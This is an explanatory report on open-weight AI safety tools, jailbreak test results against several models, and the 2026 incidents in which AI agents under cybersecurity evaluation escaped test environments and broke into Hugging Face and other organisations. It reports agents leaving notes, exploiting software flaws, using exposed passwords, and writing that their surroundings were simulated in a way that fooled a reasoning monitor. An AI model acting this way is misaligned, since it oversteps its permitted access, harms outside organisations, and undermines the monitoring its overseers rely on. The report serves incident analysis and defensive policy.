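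Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial. Alibaba trained a strict model and a lenient one on half of its data, had both label the other half, and marked the examples they disagreed on as controversial. It then swapped the halves and repeated the process. Companies that use Qwen3Guard decide whether to block or allow controversial text.

The training data contained more than 1.19 million examples, some written by people and others generated by language models, and Qwen models labelled many of them. Meta's red team labelled only roughly 14,000 examples for the original Llama Guard. The list of harms has nine categories, including one for jailbreaks in users' messages. It puts all weapons under violence and hacking under non-violent illegal acts, and has no category for model autonomy, so it isn't much more specific than Llama Guard about the dangers that the Forum's members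 discuss.

Alibaba compared Qwen3Guard with other open guard models on public datasets, several of them American, including HarmBench and NVIDIA's Aegis. On English prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard averaged an F1 score of 90.0 and Llama Guard 4 averaged 75.9. However, Alibaba picked whichever treatment of controversial text scored better on each dataset, whereas a company has to choose one setting without knowing which will suit its users. With either setting used throughout, Qwen3Guard averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older open model. It also did much worse on the newly written prompts in the ten-model study.

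Alibaba, at least, uses its own tool, Qwen3Guard. It reports that using the tool's verdicts as feedback when training a language model made the model safer without making it less helpful overall.

### Tests with public attacks

Model reports show what laboratories tested, but outside testers can better judge whether the models resist published attacks.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task.

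CAISI's result is consistent with DeepSeek's own, though some suspicion is reasonable because the announcement includes a cabinet secretary's boast that American AI "dominates". CAISI ran downloaded copies, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the test didn't involve DeepSeek's hosted filter. Its result should therefore be compared with the 85.9% that DeepSeek measured for unfiltered R1.

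The government can also be slow to share its test results. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months.

DeepSeek's later model did no better. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI in May 2026 (*Security Stress Test*). The model refused every plainly harmful request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but three simple attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. One was an unmodified jailbreak that had been posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

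FAR.AI ran these tests through DeepSeek's official service for developers, where DeepSeek could have added a filter. Either the service had no filter like the one DeepSeek built for R1, or the filter missed the attacks.

GLM-5.2 is the best counterexample. CAISI tried 31 public attacks on agents and used the most effective one against each model, with malicious instructions placed in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of them took over GLM-5.2. It also resisted longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American models, against an automated system that kept inventing new attacks. GLM-5.2 complied with few of CAISI's 30 malicious cyber requests, both with and without the best of 30 public jailbreaks.

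GLM-5.2 did worse in two other areas. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, and it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working exploits for software flaws. CAISI tested the closed models with their developers' filters on and the open-weight models without any. That is realistic for a company that downloads a model and adds no filters, but part of the difference comes from filters that the company could install.

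Testers didn't need to jailbreak Moonshot's Kimi K3 either. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting exploit development or attacks on a simulated network. The British and American testers published the assessment on July 23, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later released them.

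There is less evidence on how Kimi models handle known jailbreaks. According to a record from AVID (2026), a public database of AI flaws, an earlier model, Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, passed 100 of 256 tests in which garak, an open testing tool, tried old jailbreaks from the internet. A model fails a test when garak finds no sign of a refusal, so a failure doesn't always mean the answer was harmful.

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard includes no open-weight laboratory and one company outside the Forum, SpaceXAI, which makes Grok 4.5. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, 63 of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, and finding one cost about $58. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 worked, at about $278 each. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

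### Why missing warnings don't explain these failures

A laboratory outside the Forum can learn for free about a jailbreak that is already on social media, so exclusion from the Forum can't be the main reason the attack still works. The laboratory may not have looked for it, may have had nobody to fix it, or may have decided a fix wasn't worth the effort.

The fix needn't require many resources. In their experiment, Peng and colleagues needed only one example of a jailbreak to generate training data and retrain a filter. DeepSeek could have obtained a working example of the V3.2 jailbreak before anyone tested V4-Pro with it.

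The leaderboard also supports this explanation. Google belongs to the Forum and can receive its warnings, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro was cheap to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that every weakness the researchers found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences already exist. Other companies already use those defences and have described them publicly. Z.ai doesn't belong to the Forum, yet its model withstood every public attack on agents that CAISI tried. Four models and one counterexample are too few to measure the value of membership, but they show that access to warnings is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing well on these tests.

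This argument has limits. A private message from a colleague is harder to overlook than one post among thousands. The argument also doesn't apply to new attacks, and even well-resourced companies can't stop all of those. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts.

Some failures may have been deliberate. People who defend software also need to build exploits to check whether a flaw is serious, and Moonshot and Z.ai may have allowed this work for that reason. If so, a warning would change their decision only if it convinced them that the danger outweighed the benefit.

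### Obstacles to using the tools

Computing cost is a weak reason to leave out a guard model. The smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 88.1 on the English prompts, compared with 90.0 for the largest, both with the favourable choice of settings. DeepSeek's design is more expensive because DeepSeek-V3 is a very large model, but the keyword list means it doesn't have to process most conversations.

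Language coverage is a bigger problem. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares guard models on AI replies in several languages. The F1 score of Meta's Llama Guard 4 falls from 66.4 in English to 49.6 in Japanese and 46.8 in Arabic, while the largest Qwen3Guard stays between about 77 and 79 in all the languages listed. A developer working in Arabic who tried Meta's filter in 2025 had good reason to give up on it. Qwen3Guard officially supports 119 languages, but Alibaba translated its training data into only 15 additional languages, so for most of the others the model relies on what it learned before its safety training.

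Llama models come with a custom licence that includes rules on acceptable use, and a company's lawyers may not want to review it for a small project. Qwen3Guard avoids this problem by using the standard Apache 2.0 licence. But standard licences make it harder for a laboratory releasing a main model to protect other people. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 models had permissive open-source licences, which grant such broad rights that they leave little room for conditions on use, such as a requirement to keep the filter on. The laboratory also has no practical way to check whether anyone obeys such a condition.

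False alarms probably discourage companies more than any of this. *PGuard* (2026) reports that the largest Qwen3Guard had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on a set of simple instructions, but 13% on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Some of the flagged WildChat prompts may have deserved a flag, but at anything near that rate many customers would see refusals they didn't understand.

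Staff time is harder to measure. Downloading a benchmark takes minutes, but somebody has to read the failures, decide which ones matter and retrain the model or adjust the filter. The A.X K2 team used its own annotators and held a red-teaming event to produce 224 prompts. A start-up with four engineers may have nobody to spare for that, and even if it uses a guard model, someone still has to choose the settings.

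The market doesn't seem to reward the effort either. Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much models' documentation covered safety and governance. Meta and Google wrote more about safety than Alibaba's Qwen team, however popular the particular model was. Customers can see a model's documentation before choosing it, although documentation isn't the same as protection. If safety documentation doesn't affect their choice, a laboratory gains little from safety work that makes its model refuse more often.

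### What downloads don't show

Download figures give a sense of how many people these decisions could affect. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, according to Casper and colleagues. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 had in the same period, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss.

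Download counts don't show how widely a model is used. One company may download the same model hundreds of times as its servers restart, while another may download it once and serve a million customers. The counts also leave out people who use a model through someone else's service. Guard models have the same problem, so a high count for Qwen3Guard wouldn't show how many products had it switched on. To find that out, researchers would have to survey companies or test their products.

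### OpenAI's worst-case test

Some safety work is difficult to share even when its results are public. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous a malicious person could make the model. A normal safety test covers only the model as released, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should include the ways a malicious person could modify it.

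In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the role of an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They modified one copy of gpt-oss so that it almost never refused harmful requests and kept its general abilities. They trained other copies to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

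The biology copy did slightly better than OpenAI's closed o3 model on one of four internal tests and worse on the other three. On outside tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528. Training on 264 hacking challenges barely improved the hacking copy, and no version could complete a simulated network attack without hints. OpenAI had judged o3 below its high-risk threshold, so it concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little danger.

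Wallace and colleagues didn't give the competing open-weight models the same hostile training, so the comparison wasn't entirely even. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the other models than it was, which is a safer error than understating the danger. The researchers also warn that their training data was limited and that a determined attacker might get further.

A smaller laboratory would struggle to repeat OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. OpenAI used the same training system as for its own reasoning models. It had biology questions built with specialists, and 12 experts with doctorates provided a human score for one of the tests. It could also compare gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse harmful requests, which no other company could obtain.

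For a cheaper version, a laboratory could use public questions such as WMDP's to test a copy of its model with the refusals removed, and skip the expensive attempt to make the model more capable. This wouldn't show how much more capable a well-funded attacker could make it.

OpenAI's reassuring result also can't replace testing newer models. In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts. But Kimi K3 did this without any hostile training, which anyone who downloads the model can now add.

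## Could open tools replace a private warning?

Kimi K3 attacked a simulated network. In the same month, July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into real organisations' systems. Those involved have since published most of the dates, so readers can trace who warned whom, how long it took and whether it helped. Outside developers needed the warning too, because any laboratory that tests a capable agent can make similar mistakes. *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026) noted reports that Kimi K3 had itself escaped from a test environment.

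### Who knew, and when

The most serious incident began when OpenAI tested the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet, but they got out through a flaw in Artifactory, JFrog's program for supplying software packages, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Anthropic's models already had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access.

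The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the *Incident Report* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on its own case.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving notes and using the internet against the rules | Part of OpenAI |
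| July 6 | OpenAI reports a flaw in Artifactory | JFrog |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | The public |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |
| July 27 | Anthropic contacts Irregular and three affected organisations | Irregular and the two organisations it could reach |
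| July 30 | Anthropic discloses three incidents | The public |
| August 4 | AISI discloses its incident, having told GitHub first | The public |
| August 26 | OpenAI releases its technical report | The public |
| September 9 | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident, from January | The public |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without help. It told the police and the public before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The private warning came on July 20, a week after the intrusion had ended.

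The organisations that Anthropic's models attacked waited much longer to hear from Anthropic. The earliest of the first three incidents dates from April, so at least 88 days passed before Anthropic contacted the organisation involved. The two organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything.

A company can't warn others about a problem it hasn't recognised, but OpenAI had several chances to recognise this one. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. On July 5, after Artifactory had crashed, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The company told JFrog on July 6 and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. On July 8, the agents escaped through a different flaw. OpenAI now acknowledges that some early signs could have led to a faster response.

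OpenAI's public notice of July 21 worked well as a warning to at least one other company. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later, a decision it credits to the notice, and had found all three incidents by the following day. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum and may also have talked privately, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests it needed more than the public notice. A laboratory outside the Forum could have started the same review on the same day.

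Two other warnings failed to prevent a repeat. The first was a notice from OpenAI, after which AISI's agents took unsanctioned actions between July 25 and 28 in a test where AISI had allowed internet access. AISI admits that it didn't reconsider this choice quickly enough as models improved. The second was private and came from Anthropic, which told Irregular about the open connection on July 27. Two days later, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*, OpenAI's models reached the internet through a misconfiguration in an Irregular test and exploited a real website. Irregular may still have been tracing the fault, but the episode shows that even a direct message to the right company can come too late or take too long to act on.

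### Lessons that others could reuse

Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were already asking for more detail three days after OpenAI's first notice. Hugging Face published a long technical timeline on July 28. OpenAI did not publish its full report until August 26 (MLex, *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack*, 2026), 36 days after its first notice.

The most complete result was a software update. By July 28, JFrog had released a version of Artifactory whose notes credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws, according to Willison (2026). Anyone who runs Artifactory can install the update, whether or not they belong to a private network.

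Lessons about the models' behaviour have been harder to turn into tools. Anthropic built tests that recreate parts of the incidents, including a hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted area. In that exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has added similar tests to its pre-release checks. It also published the transcript in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, so that others could study it.

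AISI also based a test on its experience. On September 28, it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned software supply chain attacks more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people will install.

An outside developer could build a rough version of these tests from the published descriptions and run it in Inspect. The developer can apply the simplest lessons without a test. Before letting an agent attempt a hacking exercise, the developer should check whether the agent can reach the internet, specify which systems it may touch, make sure the exercise has a permitted solution, and watch while it runs. These precautions weren't secret, but two well-funded companies and a government institute still got at least some of them wrong.

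### Tools that control what an agent does

Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and the policy-reading classifiers only classify content, so they would have done little here. Other free tools limit, record or test an agent's actions. The table lists five examples from NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

| Tool | Maker | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | Nvidia | Limits what an agent can see, touch and do |
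| Cedar | Amazon | Applies exact rules about which actions an agent may take |
| ADR | Uber | Reconstructs what an agent did, from the prompt to the outcome, to help security teams find threats |
| RAMPART | Microsoft | Turns real incidents and red-team findings into tests that run again as software changes |
| Shieldstral | Mistral AI | Judges text and images, but doesn't control actions |

Tools like OpenShell and Cedar are the best fit for preventing incidents like Anthropic's. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and a rule that blocks the connection works whatever the agent believes about its surroundings. The same rule might not have been enough at OpenAI, where agents got around existing network controls through previously unknown flaws. Open tools can have such flaws too. OpenAI therefore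 recommends several independent controls, so that an agent that gets past one still faces the others.

ADR covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day at Uber, which shows that companies can record agents' behaviour on a large scale. It runs a quick check first, then examines suspicious sessions more closely. NVIDIA doesn't report how many real threats ADR catches. Someone also has to take the alerts seriously, which didn't happen at OpenAI on June 27.

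Monitors that read an agent's reasoning can miss an incident because of what the agent writes. Anthropic ran several of its monitors on records of the incidents. One type, which checks the written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Meta's AlignmentCheck also relies on an agent's written reasoning and could have the same problem.

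Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour, and the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. OpenAI found that its own automatic review system would have flagged many of its agents' dangerous actions. These results are encouraging, but each company tested its own systems on incidents it already knew about. An outside developer can install OpenShell today but has no comparable evidence of how well it would have handled such incidents.

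### The argument for openness

People who favour open tools point to the history of software. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) cites estimates that between 76% and 99% of commercial codebases contain open-source components. The Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, argues that this software became so widely used because anyone could inspect it, find flaws and fix them, and that AI should work the same way. It says a closed system can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect and insiders can't repair alone, and if everyone depends on a few such systems, one failure affects everyone.

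The argument for open tools also rests on their wide reach. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia and more than 30 other companies launched on July 27 after the Hugging Face breach, wants its members to turn their discoveries into protections that everybody can use. According to the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*, such defences also keep working when a company changes its model or supplier. ROOST's founders had a similar concern about losing access to tools after Twitter bought Smyte and cut off its customers, which can't happen with a tool that a company runs itself.

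While responding to the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff first tried to use closed frontier models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. The log was full of real attack commands, so the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff instead ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the stolen passwords in the log on those computers. CAISI had criticised GLM-5.2 for never refusing to build exploits, but a model that readily handles attack code is useful for investigating an attack.

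The Linux Foundation concludes that Hugging Face could respond only because it had access to open models. Hugging Face more modestly advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers, and adds that its experience isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models. After the attack, OpenAI removed part of the obstacle by admitting Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders better access to its models.

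The strongest counterargument is that people can only inspect what somebody has released. The evidence of OpenAI's agents leaving notes in May was in OpenAI's private records, and outside scrutiny of Llama Guard or GLM-5.2 would not have revealed it. Open release also gives attackers access. The Linux Foundation itself accepts that open weights carry real risks, because nobody can control the copies once they are out. And making a tool open doesn't guarantee that anyone will maintain it, as the lack of a successor to Llama Guard 4 shows.

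### The argument for restricted sharing

A private message can go out before anyone has written a report or prepared a fix. OpenAI told JFrog about the first Artifactory flaw one day after discovering the damage. If OpenAI had published the details that day, attackers could have used them against every other organisation running Artifactory.

Private conversations can also include details that would be dangerous or useless in public. By the time OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20, it had found a set of Hugging Face passwords among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, and had seen the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Each company had part of the explanation, and neither could sensibly have published its part and waited for someone else to match it. Comparing the parts privately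 took less than a day.

People can also be wrong in private without doing much harm. The Frontier Model Forum says information sharing can be informal and continuous, for example through briefing a government agency on preliminary results from internal red-teaming. An early public account can mislead. On July 30, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model doesn't behave as its developer intends. Six weeks later, after a fuller analysis, it revised that view and concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

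Supporters of openness can answer that a fast private warning helps only the people who receive it, and that a public one can share the lesson without the dangerous details. OpenAI's notice of July 21 (OpenAI, 2026) didn't at first name Artifactory or explain its flaw, yet it contained enough for Anthropic to know what to look for. Advising developers to check whether their test agents can reach the internet gives an attacker nothing useful. Publication also makes early mistakes easier to correct. For example, anyone can now read the Mythos 5 transcript and decide whether Anthropic's second explanation is better than its first.

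This last answer seems right for incidents like these, where the main lesson was simple and harmless. It works less well for a new jailbreak or a dangerous biology question, because the example is often an information hazard. In those cases the choice is mostly about when to share.

### Advance notice in software security

Software security has dealt with the same conflict for decades by using a private warning first and a public one later.

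1. Someone who finds a flaw tells the people who maintain the software and nobody else.
2. The maintainers prepare a fix. Until it is ready, or until an agreed date, everyone involved keeps quiet. This period is called an embargo.
3. The maintainers release the fix and describe the flaw, which gets a number in CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws.
4. Security companies and volunteers publish detection rules, which help organisations that haven't installed the fix to spot attacks.

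OpenAI follows this custom when it finds flaws in other companies' products. A second engineer reviews each finding. Under its published disclosure policy, OpenAI then prefers to write to the supplier's security address or use a private reporting form, and by default it avoids public lists of bugs.

The CVE Program sets a firm time limit on private warnings from AI researchers who find software flaws. Organisations called CNAs can assign CVE numbers to flaws. A Frontier AI Researcher CNA must tell the software's supplier that the supplier can choose which CNA assigns the number and publishes the record. If the supplier isn't a CNA itself, the researcher can assign the number and publish the record 72 hours after contacting it, provided no other CNA has already done so.

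That limit applies only to the catalogue record, so nobody has to finish a fix in three days. JFrog's update was available within 22 days of OpenAI's first report, and it also covered flaws that OpenAI found later. Still, a deadline stops a supplier from keeping a flaw out of the catalogue indefinitely by doing nothing.

A deadline could help outside developers a great deal. In the invented jailbreak timeline from earlier, a developer able to retrain its own filter was protected after 105 days, 91 of which it spent waiting for publication. If the finder had released a usable example after 30 days, the developer would have been protected after 44. Attackers would also have had the example sooner, so the gain depends on how many developers can retrain their filters that quickly.

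### Where the comparison fails

A software flaw usually has a patch, and installing it normally fixes the flaw. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), security specialist Jacob Krell points out that a model's misconduct may have no patch. When an agent uses access it shouldn't have, there is no flaw to catalogue, and the agent may behave differently the next time, so a detection rule has no fixed pattern to match.

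Anthropic's results support this. The company searched its training records for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and didn't find a single cause. Its newer models behaved better in the recreated exercise but still took harmful actions in about 30% of runs. A software flaw wouldn't be considered fixed if the attack still worked that often. A start-up running Qwen also can't install the improvement, because it is part of Anthropic's models.

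Deciding whom to tell is also harder. JFrog makes Artifactory, so OpenAI had only one company to notify. A jailbreak may work on dozens of models from different companies, and thousands of people may be running modified copies of the open-weight ones. An embargo that included all of them would probably leak. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a central organisation to receive reports of AI flaws and coordinate the response among those affected. It also called for a standard report form and legal protection for researchers acting in good faith. At the time, these researchers often had no safe way to report a flaw and no one to distribute their findings.

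The comparison works much better for the software around a model. JFrog could patch Artifactory, and a developer can copy a network rule exactly. For many agent incidents, the information about this software may be the more useful part of the warning.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On August 4, 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would combine private reports with public lessons. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped draft the proposal. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares SAFE to a NASA system that collects confidential reports of aviation incidents to identify recurring problems.

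The draft invites AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, so a start-up that the Frontier Model Forum would not admit could take part. Governments could attend as "non-controlling observers". The exchange would apply to both open and closed systems, and its independent governing body would represent different parts of the industry so that no single company controlled the findings.

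Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes what members would have to report, including an AI system that enters or exploits another organisation's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation. Members would also report certain near misses and preserve evidence such as prompts, records of the agent's actions and the permissions it had. Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so members would have to report such an event even if the agent believed it was in a simulation.

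The table compares the proposed deadlines, as Axios and Cybersecurity Dive report them, with what OpenAI did after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on July 20.

| Duty under the draft | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible | Told Hugging Face the same day |
| Notify customers of a credible data exposure | 72 hours | Found no effect on its own customers' data |
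| Send SAFE a confidential report | 4 business days | Published a notice after 1 day |
| Publish preliminary facts, when appropriate | 30 days | Included preliminary findings in that notice |
| Report on repairs | 90 days | Published its planned changes after 37 days |

OpenAI would have met every deadline without SAFE, so this evidence suggests that the exchange would not have sped up disclosure much once the company understood what had happened. It could have made more difference earlier. On May 26, OpenAI's agents used exposed passwords belonging to Hugging Face users to create a repository on the site, which looks like unauthorised access to another company's system. A team at OpenAI noticed forbidden internet use at around the same time. If the team had recognised the whole event that day, the confidential report would have been due on June 1, 40 days before the agents broke into Hugging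 Face.

The discovery of July 5 is harder to judge. Agents had taken control of a program inside OpenAI, which might count as a near miss. If it does, a report would have been due by July 9, two days before the break-in. In that time, SAFE's staff would have had to read it, see its importance and warn Hugging Face, which is a lot to expect of any organisation. Krell thinks near misses would be the most valuable reports, because companies almost never publish them.

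SAFE would analyse the private reports for repeated failures and, where appropriate, publish open tools based on its findings: tests, detection rules, recommended settings, incident response instructions, and policies that software can apply directly. A developer that already uses Osprey or Cedar could adapt a published rule to its own system without seeing the report behind it.

### Objections to SAFE

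The proposal was still a draft in September, when the Alliance's website listed it as a current request for comments. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether SAFE has begun accepting reports.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the most revealing incidents, may not take part in SAFE. Cybersecurity Dive noted in August that neither belonged to the Alliance. Microsoft and Amazon, also members of the Frontier Model Forum, had joined, so SAFE wouldn't be limited to companies outside the frontier. But a warning exchange for agents would lose much of its value if the developers of the strongest agents reported elsewhere.

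Legal risk could discourage even the companies that join SAFE from reporting. SAFE offers no safe harbour, meaning a promise that a company won't face certain penalties because of what it reports. TinyFish argues that opponents in a lawsuit could demand the records a company preserves to help others learn. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that companies were keen to share and that there had been very little pushback. But they were responding to a draft, and a company's lawyers may feel differently after a serious incident, such as its agent breaking into a bank's systems.

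Pilots can report their own mistakes on better terms than AI developers can. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, once reported himself to NASA's system after he misunderstood air traffic control and briefly entered controlled airspace without permission. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he says he trusted the system because NASA can't punish pilots, has no commercial interest in the outcome, and protects their identities, and because prompt reporting brings limited immunity for accidental violations. SAFE has no public body in NASA's role. A reader replying to the article doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after a summer of escapes.

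Accascina also worries that the lessons will stay among the members and that developers elsewhere will repeat mistakes the members already understand. He proposes that reports stay confidential and lessons become public by default, with exceptions that are narrow, documented, open to review and temporary. The company whose system failed could correct errors but couldn't decide alone what to withhold.

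That default may matter more to a small laboratory than the right to join. A team of four engineers would struggle to preserve every record and write a confidential report within four business days, but it could install a published detection rule in an afternoon.
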